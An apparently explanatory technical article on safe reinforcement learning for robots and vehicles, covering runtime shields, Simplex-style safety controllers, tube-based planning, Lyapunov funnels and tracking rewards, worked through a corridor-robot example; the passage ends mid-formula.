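# Runtime shields and reference-trajectory constraints in safe reinforcement learning

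## The control loop, the reference and the shield

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by trial and error. It learns a policy, a function that maps the observed state of a machine to an action. Such a policy may steer a robot, car or drone very well, but training does not guarantee that the machine will stay within limits, such as keeping clear of walls or below a certain speed. Engineers add that guarantee in two ways. One is to compute a reference trajectory in advance, a timed plan of where the machine should be, and bound how far the policy may stray from it. The other is to place a shield between the policy and the machine, a component that checks each action or plan while the machine runs and replaces unsafe ones. Many designs do both, because a shield that rejects an action needs a replacement, and a stored trajectory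 works well as one.

### A robot in a corridor

A small example makes the terms concrete. A robot drives along a straight corridor with a wall on either side. Its forward motion can look after itself. What matters is the lateral offset e, the distance in metres from the centre line (positive to the left, negative to the right), and the lateral speed v. With a prime for the rate of change, the two obey

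e' = v
v' = u + w

Here u is the lateral acceleration that the controller commands, and w is a disturbance, such as a sloping floor or a slipping wheel. The motors can deliver at most 2 m/s² in either direction, and the designers assume that |w| never exceeds 0.5 m/s². The robot must keep |e| below 1 m. Control engineers call this system a double integrator because integrating the acceleration once gives speed and integrating again gives position. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the same system without the disturbance as its standard example, with a car and one wall instead of a robot and two walls.

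In the vocabulary of RL the pair (e, v) is the state and u the action. Time advances in short steps. At each step the policy reads the state and returns an action, the robot moves, and the policy reads the new state. This is a closed loop: every action changes the state on which the next action depends. The usual model of such a loop is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward, a number that the designer attaches to each step. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, define the return as the discounted sum

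R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. An optimal policy is one that maximises the expected return.

The trouble is that the expected penalty shrinks as collisions become rarer. Suppose the robot loses 100 points for touching the wall, and a fast, swerving style of driving earns 3 points more per run than a careful one but touches the wall once in fifty runs. The expected penalty is 2 points per run, so the fast style comes out 1 point ahead, and a learner that perfectly maximizes expected reward will adopt it. If the designer raises the penalty to 1,000 points, careful driving wins. But a style that earns the same 3 extra points and touches the wall only once in five hundred runs again has an expected penalty of 2 points, so it beats careful driving. For any finite penalty, a faster style that collides rarely enough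 will still have a higher expected score.

The agent also learns about the penalty only by incurring it. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey article in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, points out that safety is not guaranteed even after the agent has stopped exploring and takes the action it estimates to be best. The article includes two demonstrations with a simulated delivery drone on a grid. In one, a second drone actively tries to collide with the first, and an agent penalized for each collision learns to avoid them only after many collisions. In the other, wind has a 5% chance of blowing the drone off course. The agent settles on the shortest and narrowest route between the buildings, with a relatively high risk of hitting one, even though each crash reduces its reward. Both environments are very simple, but the second result is what we would expect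 from the arithmetic above.

### Paths, trajectories and tracking

A path is a curve in space with no timing, such as the centre line of the corridor. A reference trajectory adds the timing. For example, it might require the robot to be on the centre line at the fifth second, ten metres from the door, with no lateral speed. Timing matters as soon as anything else moves, since two robots whose paths cross will collide only if they reach the crossing together. It also determines what the motors have to do. Lateral acceleration in a bend grows with the square of the speed, so taking the same bend twice as fast needs four times the acceleration. A robot may therefore be able to follow a path slowly but not at the speed the trajectory requires.

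Planning is the work of producing the reference, usually before the run and always without knowing which disturbances will come. Tracking is the work of staying near it during the run. A tracking controller is a classical feedback law that measures the deviation and pushes back. For the corridor, where the lateral part of the reference is simply e = 0 and v = 0, the obvious law is

u = −k₁e − k₂v

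with two positive constants, the gains. The first term acts like a spring and the second like a damper.

Tracking is never exact. If the floor slopes steadily, the robot comes to rest at an offset of w/k₁, where the spring force balances the slope. With k₁ = 1 and the full disturbance of w = 0.5 m/s², it settles half a metre to one side, well inside the limit but far from the planned path. A reference trajectory alone is therefore a poor guide to where the robot will be. To be useful, it needs a tube around it, a region that the robot provably never leaves as long as the disturbance stays within its bound.

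### How strictly a limit can hold

"The robot must keep |e| below 1 m" can mean several things. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) expresses a safety requirement as a function c of state, action and disturbance that should not exceed zero. For the corridor, c can be |e| − 1. The paper then distinguishes three levels of safety.

A hard constraint requires c ≤ 0 at every time step. The proof that it holds depends on assumptions, which in the corridor include the bound on w. If the floor pushes the robot sideways at 0.7 m/s², the proof no longer applies, even if the robot stays clear of the wall.

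A probabilistic constraint requires c ≤ 0 to hold with at least a stated probability p, and its strictness depends greatly on the period p covers. Brunke and colleagues state p for each time step. If errors are independent, 99.9% per step allows a 63% chance of at least one violation over 1,000 steps. In a run with no end, an event with a fixed small probability at every step will eventually happen, so *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends a finite horizon for many probabilistic guarantees, such as the length of the mission or the life of the battery.

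A soft constraint only discourages violations. One version permits c to exceed zero by some slack and charges for the slack in the objective. The version that dominates in RL is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It keeps the reward and adds a second tally, a cost, whose expected total must stay within a budget d:

E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d

Let the cost in the corridor be 1 for each time step with |e| ≥ 1 m and 0 otherwise, and let d be 0.1. A hundred runs may then contain ten violating steps. The limit allows these to be spread over ten runs or to occur all in one. A traditional way of solving a CMDP is the Lagrangian method, which subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and raises the weight while the policy exceeds the limit. This improves on a penalty guessed in advance because the designer sets the tolerable amount of violation and the algorithm finds the weight, but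 the limit still applies only to the average over runs.

Real systems combine the levels. Brunke and colleagues note that limits on the input are typically hard, whereas limits on the state may be soft. For example, the corridor robot's motors cannot exceed 2 m/s² whatever the policy outputs, but no such mechanism stops the robot from hitting the wall.

### What a reference does for a learned policy

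The least demanding way to use a reference is as a target in training. The designer penalizes distance e from the reference, for example by adding −e² to the reward at each step, and the policy learns to stay close. This is a soft constraint, and nothing enforces it after training.

A reference can also supply a baseline for the policy to correct. The tracking controller issues the main command, and a learned residual policy adds a correction to it. Brunke and colleagues describe a related scheme from adaptive control, in which a factor between 0 and 1 scales the learned term and drops towards 0 where the learned model is uncertain. Capping the correction makes it possible to include the learned part in a proof as one more disturbance. If the designers of the corridor robot reserve 0.5 m/s² for the residual policy, the tracking controller has to withstand an unknown push of up to 1 m/s² with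 the remaining 1.5 m/s² of motor acceleration. That is feasible, but the policy's share both adds to the push and reduces the acceleration available to counter it.

The reference can also serve as the centre line of a bound. The policy can take any action that keeps the system within a set distance of the reference, and some mechanism enforces that limit. The bound needs to be wide enough to leave the policy something to learn, but narrow enough to exclude unsafe states.

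The last arrangement reverses the roles, so the policy proposes the reference trajectory and a checker tests all of it before the machine carries out any part. This check is of little use unless the machine has a safe manoeuvre ready in case a proposal fails.

### The shield

A constraint in a CMDP shapes the policy only during training. If the trained policy later issues a bad command in an unfamiliar state, the constraint does not stop that command from reaching the motors. A shield remains in the control loop after training. Hobbs and colleagues call it a run time assurance mechanism (control engineers also say safety filter) and describe it as a function that takes the state and the policy's desired action and returns the action the machine will execute. The returned action must be safe and, subject to this, as close as possible to the desired one. In the variant that Alshiekh and colleagues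 place before the policy, the shield instead gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. Either kind can operate during training as well as afterwards.

The arrangement is appealing because the proof concerns only the shield, not the policy. A neural network with a million parameters is no harder to shield than one with a hundred, and engineers who retrain the policy need not verify the shield again. With a CMDP, by contrast, every new policy needs a new estimate of its costs. But the proof relies on a model of the machine, and Hobbs and colleagues say the guarantee is void when the real system deviates significantly from that model. They also do not present run time assurance as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

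A shield must check whether the system can stay within its limits, as well as whether it is within them now. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set, the states that currently break no rule, from the safe set, the states from which the system can continue to break none. A car moving at 100 miles per hour towards a wall two feet away is in the constraint set because it has not hit the wall, but it is outside the safe set because it cannot stop in time. The same can be true of a robot on the corridor's centre line with a lateral speed of 1.8 m/s. At full braking of 2 m/s², it stops after 1.8²/(2 × 2) = 0.81 m, which is inside the limit. But if the disturbance pushes against the braking throughout, only 1.5 m/s² remains, and the robot needs 1.8²/(2 × 1.5) = 1.08 m, which exceeds the limit. A shield that checked only the offset e, which is zero on the centre line, would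 not intervene.

The shield needs a control-invariant set, which is a set of states from which some allowed action always keeps the system in the set. School physics is enough to find one for a system with two variables, but for a walking robot or an aircraft, finding one is often the hardest part of the design. A common workaround is to fix a backup controller, such as "brake fully", and check at each step whether it would still succeed from the state the machine is about to enter.

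### Where the idea came from

That last test predates its use in RL and goes back to the Simplex architecture, which researchers at the Software Engineering Institute in Pittsburgh built in the 1990s to upgrade control software in factories and weapons systems that could not be shut down. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) starts from a weakness in the standard practice of running copies of a program on several computers and taking a majority vote. An upgrade has no effect until most of the computers have it, and by then a bug in it can bring down the system. Simplex instead lets an untrusted new controller run the plant while a trusted safety unit stands ready to take over. In one demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while members of the audience rewrote the control software,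 inserting any bugs they liked. The paper reports that their changes could improve the control but never degrade it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the scheme to a vapour deposition process in semiconductor manufacturing.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) calls a state recoverable if the safety controller, starting from it, keeps every future state admissible. The decision module lets the complex controller act for one more control interval only if the system would stay in admissible states during that interval and after the safety controller then took over. A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore always remains in one, provided that the safety controller and the decision module execute correctly.

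This argument applies whatever the reason for distrusting the main controller, which may even be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot of an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground collision avoidance system, installed less than two years before, rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. Hobbs and colleagues present the rescue as run time assurance with a human in place of the policy. Later work relaxed the requirements for the backup controller. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses checks at run time instead of proving the backup controller in advance, so even a neural network can serve as the backup. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends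 the pattern from control to perception.

The word "shield" comes from computer science. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) addresses hardware designs too complex to verify. It proposes automatically generating a small component, the shield, that corrects a design's output whenever that output would violate one of a few critical properties. Its example is a traffic light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The two roads must never have green at the same time, and both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. A shield that always showed red on both roads would satisfy these rules, so the paper also requires minimum interference, which means that the shield may alter the output only when it must, and then as little as possible.

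Alshiekh and colleagues attached this shield to a learning agent in an August 2017 preprint, published at a conference the following year. They defined safe RL as learning an optimal policy while satisfying a safety specification during both learning and execution, which rules out the usual approach of letting the agent crash early in training and improve later. In 2018, Fulton and Platzer independently developed a similar scheme for continuous systems, using a theorem prover for verification. The tools have since become much more convenient. With the toolkit in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a single call in an ordinary training script generates the formal model of a grid world, so the user need not write the model or even look at it. The software then computes the shield from the model once, before training starts.

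## Planning a reference and sizing the tube around it

Whether a reference trajectory keeps a machine safe depends on how closely the machine can follow it. The plan must leave some of the motors' acceleration for feedback to correct deviations, and enough distance from walls to allow for those deviations. Designers therefore work in a loop. They choose a model of the machine, compute a trajectory that the model can follow, choose a feedback law, bound the tracking error under that law, subtract the bound from the limits, and plan again within what is left.

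### Computing a trajectory the machine can follow

A trajectory is feasible if it obeys the model's equations of motion and needs no more input than the machine can deliver. If the planner models the corridor robot as a point that can change direction instantly, it will produce corners that the real robot cannot take.

The general way to find a feasible trajectory is to solve an optimal control problem, in which a numerical solver chooses the inputs that minimize an objective while respecting the dynamics and the limits. Jaffar (2026), in *Computing Invariant Reachable Sets through Sum-of-Squares Programming*, does this for a unicycle, a simple robot that drives at up to 0.75 m/s and turns. He splits the trajectory into 39 intervals, holds the speed and turn rate constant within each, and lets the solver choose these values and the length of the intervals. The objective is the control effort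 plus a multiple of the total duration. For each interval, a set of equations links the state at the start to the state at the end. These equations only approximate the dynamics, and Jaffar neglects the error.

If the planner minimises only duration, the result is a minimum-time trajectory. Suppose the corridor robot has to move from the centre line to a line 0.8 m to the left, to get past a parked trolley, and must start and finish with no lateral speed. The fastest way is to accelerate fully for the first half of the distance and brake fully for the second. With acceleration a, this takes 2√(0.8/a) seconds, or 1.26 s at the motors' limit of 2 m/s². The motors then have nothing in reserve, so if the floor pushes against the motion, they cannot supply the extra acceleration that the tracking controller commands.

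Racing cars have the same problem. *Parsimonious disturbance-aware minimum-time planning with parametric uncertainty* (2026) notes that the fastest trajectory lies on the friction limit of the tyres, so penalizing the plan's sensitivity to disturbances moves it along that limit without creating any margin. To create margin, the designer has to tighten the limits. In *Disturbance-aware minimum-time planning strategies for motorsport vehicles with probabilistic safety certificates*, Gulisano, Masoni and colleagues (2025) predicted how a car's deviations would spread on a sector of the Barcelona-Catalunya circuit and tightened the friction and track limits to match. The fastest plan without this tightening was infeasible under the same disturbances. They compared predictions of the spread with and without the feedback controller in the calculation. Both versions met the required safety probability,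 but the one with feedback lost less lap time because it did not reserve space for errors that the controller would correct.

A system is differentially flat if its whole state and its inputs follow from a few output curves and their derivatives. This simplifies planning, because one can draw a smooth curve and check its derivatives against the limits without solving an optimal control problem. The corridor robot is a trivial case, since the first derivative of a curve e(t) is the lateral speed and the second is the acceleration. Quadrotors are also flat, with position and yaw angle as the outputs (Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues, 2025, *Leveling the Playing Field*). A quadrotor's thrust acts along its own axis, so the acceleration of the desired curve determines how the drone must tilt. The classical geometric controller uses this relation to convert a desired acceleration into a desired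 orientation. A curve drawn this way will usually be slower than the optimum. A standard fifth-degree polynomial takes the corridor robot 0.8 m to the side in 1.52 s at a peak of 2 m/s², against 1.26 s for the minimum-time manoeuvre.

### The tube in the corridor

Take the centre line as the reference and the feedback law u = −4e − 4v. Substituting it into the equations of motion gives

e″ + 4e′ + 4e = w

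A very short push of unit strength at time zero produces the offset t·exp(−2t), which grows for half a second and then dies away. Any disturbance amounts to a long series of such pushes, and the offset at any moment is the sum of what remains of each. Since t·exp(−2t) never changes sign, the worst the floor can do is to push in one direction at full strength all the time. If the robot starts on the reference, then

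|e| ≤ 0.5 × ∫ t·exp(−2t) dt = 0.5 × 1/4 = 0.125 m

with the integral running from zero to infinity. A steady slope is therefore the worst case, and the bound agrees with the resting offset w/k₁ for k₁ = 4.

The same method bounds the acceleration that the feedback can command. After a unit push, the controller commands −4(1 − t)·exp(−2t), which changes sign after one second, so the worst disturbance reverses once. The integral of the command's absolute value is about 1.27, and half of that gives a maximum feedback acceleration of 0.64 m/s². A similar calculation bounds the lateral speed at 0.18 m/s. This leaves the planner a half-width of 1 − 0.125 = 0.875 m and an acceleration of 2 − 0.64 = 1.36 m/s².

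Because the system is linear, the deviation from any other feasible reference obeys the same equation and the tube size stays the same. The designer can compute the tube once and plan the reference afterwards. The 0.8 m shift still fits inside the tightened limit, but the tightening needed for the guarantee increases its minimum time from 1.26 s to 1.53 s.

Stiffer feedback shrinks the tube, but sensor error and delay, which the model omits, limit the gains in practice. The present feedback law is u = −a²e − 2av with a = 2. For any law of this form, the tube's half-width is 0.5/a², while the bound on the feedback effort stays at 0.64 m/s² for every a. In the model, the designer could therefore make the tube as thin as he likes without raising that bound. With a = 10, the half-width would be 5 mm. But the gain on the offset would then be 100, and a position sensor error of 2 cm would make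 the controller command 2 m/s², the whole capacity of the motors.

### The formal definition

Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, define the tube for systems with both a bounded disturbance and unknown parameters, such as air drag or tyre friction. Let S be the set of safe states, U the set of allowed inputs and G the goal. The nominal trajectory consists of states p(t) and inputs q(t) from a start time t₀ to a final time t₁. Around it lies a cross-section E(t), a closed and bounded set of deviations that includes zero. The tube is

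Ω(t) = p(t) ⊕ E(t)

where A ⊕ B stands for all sums of an element of A and an element of B. The opposite operation, A ⊖ B, is the Pontryagin difference. It contains the points that stay in A whichever element of B one adds to them. The tube is robust controlled-invariant if it meets two conditions. One is that the nominal plan satisfies tightened constraints:

p(t) ∈ S ⊖ E(t)
q(t) ∈ U ⊖ ΔU(t)
p(t₁) ∈ G ⊖ E(t₁)

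ΔU(t) is the set of corrections that the feedback may add to the planned input. The other condition is that some feedback law keeps x(t) in Ω(t) until t₁ whenever x(t₀) lies in Ω(t₀), for every allowed disturbance and every possible parameter value. Safety then follows directly, because the plan plus any deviation in E(t) is still in S.

E(t) is a set of states, so in the corridor it is a region in the plane of offset and speed, not just a strip 0.125 m wide. A robot 0.12 m to the left of the reference and moving further left at 0.18 m/s is within the separate bounds on offset and speed, but if the floor also pushes left at full strength, the offset will reach about 0.15 m. A shield that monitors the tube therefore has to check both variables together. The tube also includes timing, so a robot that is exactly on the path but behind schedule has left the tube. Contouring control avoids this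 restriction by letting progress along the path vary.

### Tube model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) solves the planning problem anew at every time step over a short horizon, applies the first input and then plans again. Tube MPC adds a tube to this for systems in which the state changes from one step to the next as

x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w

with matrices A and B and a disturbance w from a known set W. The optimizer plans a nominal state z and input v without any disturbance, and the machine applies u = v + K(x − z), where the matrix K contains the feedback gains. Subtracting the nominal equation from the real one leaves the deviation d = x − z with

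d⁺ = (A + BK)d + w

The plan has dropped out, just as it did in the corridor. A deviation that starts at zero always stays in the set

D = W ⊕ (A + BK)W ⊕ (A + BK)²W ⊕ …

which *System Level Disturbance Reachable Sets and their Application to Tube-based MPC* (2021) uses to tighten the constraints at every step of the horizon. Each term is what remains of a disturbance from one step further back, so the sum plays the part of the integral above. The inputs need a matching tube: according to *Parallel Explicit Tube Model Predictive Control* (2019), they lie in v ⊕ KD. An infinite sum of sets is awkward to compute, but if the feedback is stable, every disturbance shrinks after enough steps to a fraction ρ of the original set W. *Learning-based Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control* (2023) relies on this fact to obtain a slightly larger set from finitely many terms.

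Using the full set D at every step is more cautious than necessary when each new plan starts from the measured state, because the deviation starts at zero and takes time to build up. In the corridor, the margin would be 0.03 m after half a second, 0.07 m after one second and 0.11 m after two. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) applies this kind of growing margin to a two-wheeled robot that balances like an inverted pendulum, with a disturbance of up to 0.075 volts on the motor input.

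Replanning also requires that a plan still exist at the next step. This property is called recursive feasibility, and predictive safety filters depend on it too. The usual proof constructs the next plan by dropping the first step of the previous one and appending one step of a simple terminal controller. This works if every plan ends in a set of states where the terminal controller is known to be safe.

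The online problem is no larger than that of ordinary MPC, since tightening only changes the numbers in the constraints. The offline work is also modest if the designer needs only the margin for each constraint, because each margin is a sum of single numbers. Describing the sets themselves takes much more computation as the number of state variables grows. A box has 4 corners with two state variables and 4,096 with twelve, and adding sets together produces more corners. For nonlinear systems, Calafiore (2026) points out in *Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates* that the deviation may depend strongly on the nominal state and input, so the tube can change with the plan and lose its convex shape.

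### Funnels from Lyapunov functions

A funnel is a tube whose width changes along the trajectory, and designers usually compute it for one nonlinear trajectory at a time. They look for a Lyapunov function V, a measure of the deviation that is zero on the reference and positive elsewhere, and for a level ρ(t). The funnel at time t consists of all deviations with V ≤ ρ(t). To show that nothing escapes, it is enough to check the boundary:

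if V = ρ, then dV/dt ≤ dρ/dt

A state on the edge may move outwards, but no faster than the edge itself.

Checking this is hard because there are infinitely many boundary states. If all functions are polynomials, the condition is that a certain polynomial is never negative. One way to prove this is to write the polynomial as a sum of squares, as in x² − 2x + 2 = (x − 1)² + 1. Finding such a sum is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimization problem for which reliable solvers exist. The test may reject a safe funnel, because some polynomials are never negative but cannot be written as a sum of squares.

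Jaffar begins with a time-varying linear quadratic regulator, a feedback law that balances squared deviations against squared inputs. He computes it backwards from the end of the trajectory and uses its cost function as the first guess for V. He then approximates the dynamics around the reference with third-degree polynomials and alternates between two optimizations. The first fixes the funnel and looks for a proof that it is invariant. The second fixes the proof's auxiliary polynomials and shrinks the funnel. For the unicycle, the procedure stopped after four rounds, with an inlet 2,205 times the volume of the outlet. Success depends on a good initial guess. Of the 16 he tried, five succeeded, four failed in the first round, and seven violated the required inlet or outlet sets, which can be checked before running the solver.

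The strong contraction makes it possible to chain funnels. If the outlet of one fits inside the inlet of the next, the robot can pass between them and keep the guarantee. A funnel also stays valid when shifted to another place, provided the vehicle's dynamics do not depend on position. A robot can therefore carry a library of funnels and string them together as it discovers obstacles. *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning* (2016) tested this approach on models of a ground vehicle and a quadrotor, and then on a small fixed-wing aeroplane in flight.

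Jaffar acknowledges that his certificate covers only the polynomial approximation of the dynamics, and only at the 39 points in time where he checks it. He tested 39,000 boundary states per funnel against the true equations and found no violation in any of three funnels, but the smallest margin was only 0.6%, and sampling cannot rule out violations elsewhere. Two other gaps matter for a safety case. His planned inputs respect the motor limits, but the feedback added to them can exceed those limits inside the certified funnel, which he says is rare in practice. His model also has no disturbance term, so the funnel shows that a robot that starts off the reference will converge towards it, but does not cover a sloping floor. He proposes to bound the approximation error and include it as a disturbance in future work.

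### FaSTrack's game between planner and tracker

Both methods above assume that the planner uses the same model as the tracking controller. Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2021), in *FaSTrack*, drop this assumption so that the planner can be fast. The planner works with a crude model, such as a point that moves at any velocity up to a limit, and a detailed model of the machine chases it. To find out how far apart the two can get, the designers set up a pursuit-evasion game. The planner and the disturbance try to increase the distance, and the tracker tries to reduce it. The value of the game from a given relative state r is the largest distance that will occur if all sides play optimally:

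V(r) = max over planner and disturbance, min over tracker, of the largest distance over time

The smallest value of V determines the tracking error bound. The bound holds for every plan because it assumes the worst case, in which the planner always moves the reference away from the robot. Real planners don't do this, so the true error will normally be smaller.

In the corridor, the game can be solved by hand. The planner moves a point sideways at up to 0.5 m/s and can reverse it instantly. The robot can rely on 1.5 m/s² of acceleration, which is the motors' 2 m/s² minus the disturbance. The worst case is when the robot is moving left at 0.5 m/s and the point starts moving right at the same speed. By the time the robot matches the point's velocity, their relative position has shifted by (2 × 0.5)²/(2 × 1.5) = 0.33 m. The best tracker trails the point by half this distance before the reversal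 and by half on the other side after it. The bound is therefore 0.17 m, compared with 0.125 m for a planner that respects the robot's acceleration, so the cruder planning model saves computation during the run but needs more space. The bound grows with the square of the planner's speed, and at 1 m/s it would be 0.67 m, which would take up most of the corridor.

During the run, the software enlarges every obstacle it detects by the tracking error bound and plans around the enlarged obstacles. When the error nears the bound, the software looks up the optimal tracking command in a stored table. Otherwise, any controller may act, including a learned policy. In one simulation, a car with five state variables followed a planner with three. The bound was 0.065 in the simulation's length units, and the error stayed below 0.05 under random disturbances. Planning took about 66 ms per step and the table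 look-up about 2 ms.

Most of the computation goes into the table. Chen and colleagues compute V on a grid, and each additional state variable multiplies the number of grid points by the number of points per axis. The car needed about 55 million points, and they describe five dimensions as the method's limit. They could handle a quadrotor with ten state variables only because its motion separates into two horizontal parts with four variables each and a vertical part with two. The quadrotor's bound was about 0.9 m, which is a lot of clearance for a drone that has to fly between obstacles.

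The published computing times show the different growth rates. The funnel times are for one round of Jaffar's two optimizations with his simplest settings.

| System | State variables | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 3 | Funnel, one round | 8 s |
| Cart with pole | 4 | Funnel, one round | 7 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | Funnel, one round | 4.6 min |
| Quadrotor, vertical motion | 2 | FaSTrack grid | 15 s |
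| Quadrotor, horizontal motion | 4 | FaSTrack grid | 12 h |
| Car | 5 | FaSTrack grid | 23 h |

The comparison is rough because the computers differed and because a funnel covers one trajectory while the grid covers every plan. The cart's calculation also took less time than the unicycle's because Jaffar checked it at 24 points in time instead of 39. Still, the funnel calculation handled twelve variables in minutes, whereas a grid with 30 points per axis would need about 5 × 10¹⁷ points. Funnel calculations also have a size limit, not far beyond this. The main matrix in Jaffar's program has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 rows for n state variables, which is 10 for the unicycle and 91 for the quadrotor. When he allowed higher-degree polynomials in the proof, the quadrotor's matrix grew to 455 rows and the run did not finish on his machine.

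*Parameterized Fast and Safe Tracking (FaSTrack) using Deepreach* (2024) replaces the grid with a neural network that approximates V, so the method can handle higher dimensions. The bound is then only as good as the approximation, and the guarantee does not hold until the network's error is bounded separately.

### When the margin comes from measurements

All three methods assume a bound on the disturbance, and a cautious bound wastes space. One remedy is to measure how far the machine actually strays from the reference. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), a planner for a robot that balances on a ball, keeps the structure of tube MPC and FaSTrack but replaces the computed margin with an empirical one. It still derives the planner's acceleration limit from the tilt that the tracking controller permits, so the two layers have consistent input limits.

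In *Control-Informed Constraint Adaptation in Minimum-Time Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Racing*, Schwehn, Langmann and colleagues (2026) at the Technical University of Munich present a racing planner that adjusts its safety margins as it drives. It starts with a fixed margin along both edges of the track. After each lap it compares the driven line, metre by metre, with an ideal racing line computed in advance, and shifts the margins to bring the car closer to that line on the next lap. They tried four update rules in a detailed simulation of the Yas Marina circuit. With fixed margins the car lapped in 116.70 s. The simplest rule, which adds up the deviations of all earlier laps, cut this to 114.91 s by the fifth lap. The typical deviation from the racing line fell from 0.86 m to 0.41 m, and planning still took a median of 25 to 30 ms. The other rules were at least half a second slower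 at their best. One of them, a low-pass filter, improved lap times quickly at first but lost some time in the last lap because the margins had become too aggressive for the tracking controller.

The gain is considerable for a change that needs almost no computation, but it is weak evidence of safety. There is no proof that the car stays on the track, and five simulated laps of one circuit are too few to reveal a rare departure. The planner computes its own trajectory instead of following the racing line, so the measured deviation from that line combines the controller's tracking error with the difference between the planned trajectory and the racing line. The update rules also assume that the error at each point on the track is mostly the same on every lap.

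The corridor example shows how that last assumption can fail. Suppose the floor at one spot pushes the robot to the right at 0.3 m/s² on every run, so that it passes 0.075 m to the right of its plan. A learner of this type compensates by moving the planner's left limit from 0.875 m to 0.95 m. This corrects the average error but takes 0.075 m from the space reserved for variation around it. If the floor later pushes the robot to the left at 0.5 m/s², which is still within the designers' original assumption, a robot on the new limit drifts to 0.95 + 0.125 = 1.075 m and hits the wall. With the old limit, it would just have stayed clear.

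A measured margin can have a statistical guarantee, though a weaker one. Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, use conformal prediction, which bounds the error of any predictor from a sample of its past errors. They run planned control sequences on the real robot for several planning problems and record the largest deviation from the plan in each. For a 95% guarantee from 99 problems, the margin is the 95th smallest of these deviations. With fewer than 19 problems, no finite margin gives that guarantee. They then shrink the free space and the goal by the margin and plan with the approximate model as if it were exact. The guarantee is an average over planning problems drawn from the same source as the sample. If one room in ten is difficult, a robot that fails in half of the difficult rooms and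 in none of the others still meets the 95%. The theory also requires each recorded deviation to be the largest over all control sequences that solve the problem under the approximate model, but in practice one can try only a few.

Calafiore calibrates a whole tube in this way for linear systems. Suppose an engineer records 1,000 error trajectories and takes the smallest tube of a fixed shape that contains them all. His formula then reduces to

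(1 − ε)¹⁰⁰⁰ = β

where ε bounds the risk that the next error trajectory leaves the tube and β is the chance that the recorded sample was misleading. With β = 0.1%, ε comes to 0.7%. But this is the risk for one planning horizon, and the guarantee for a longer run adds up the risks of all the plans made along the way. At ten plans a second the sum passes 100% within fifteen seconds. The robot may be perfectly safe after that, but the formula no longer shows it. Calafiore states that hard safety without a time limit requires a deterministic backup in addition.

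Calafiore also requires the engineer to fix the feedback gains and the shape of the tube before looking at the calibration data, and future errors must come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. This is reasonable in a linear system, where the deviation does not depend on the plan. A racing car at the limit of its tyres is highly nonlinear, and each new margin changes its line and speed, and therefore its errors. The last lap's errors come from a plan the car will not drive again, so the certificate does not directly apply to an adaptive planner of this kind.

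A planner can keep a hard guarantee while learning if what it learns is a constant. Naveed and colleagues keep a set of all parameter values consistent with the measurements so far, and use each new measurement to rule out values under which no allowed disturbance could explain it. The true value always remains in the set, so a tube computed for the smaller set is narrower and just as safe. Their planner also makes detours to learn faster, but only after verifying that they are safe and within a cost budget. They test the method on a simulated quadrotor. The guarantee requires a correct form of the model, exact measurement of the state and a valid bound on the remaining disturbance. For the corridor robot, a thousand runs could establish the weight of its load in this way, but not that the floor will never push harder than it has so far.

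## Tying a learned policy to the reference during training

The tubes in the corridor were calculated from a feedback law with known gains. A neural network has no such gains, so the same calculation can't limit how far a learned policy strays from the reference. Designers can still train the policy to stay close by using tracking rewards, early termination of episodes, extra inputs and deviation budgets, but none of these limits how far it strays after training. They can set a limit if the policy only adds a bounded correction to a tracking controller.

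### Rewarding closeness

The simplest tie is a tracking term in the reward. If d is the distance from the reference, a common form is

reward = w₁ × (task reward) + w₂ × exp(−kd²)

with two weights and a constant k that sets how quickly the tracking term falls off. Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMimic*, used this form to teach simulated characters to walk, kick and do backflips from recordings of human motion. A recording supplies target poses but no forces, so the policy has to discover how to produce the motion. Joint angles make up 65% of the imitation reward, the positions of hands and feet 15%, and joint speeds and the centre of mass 10% each. Earlier animation systems ran a tracking controller on the recorded motion, which limited how far a character could depart from it to recover from a push. A reward leaves the character that freedom.

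The same looseness is a problem near a wall. For hands and feet, Peng and colleagues set k to 40, with distances in metres. In the corridor, this constant would give a robot 0.1 m from the centre line 67% of the tracking reward and a robot 0.3 m away only 3%. A robot that drifted from 0.3 m to the wall would therefore lose at most another 3%. If the task reward gained by being 0.3 m off outweighs the tracking reward lost, the tracking term does little to keep the robot from going further.

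Olkin, Compton and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Autonomy*, took their reward for a running humanoid robot from control theory. They collect the errors in position and speed in a vector η and compute V = ηᵀPη, a Lyapunov function like those behind the funnels. The tracking part of the reward is

10 exp(−V/σ₁) − 5 clip((dV/dt + λV)/σ₂, 0, 1)

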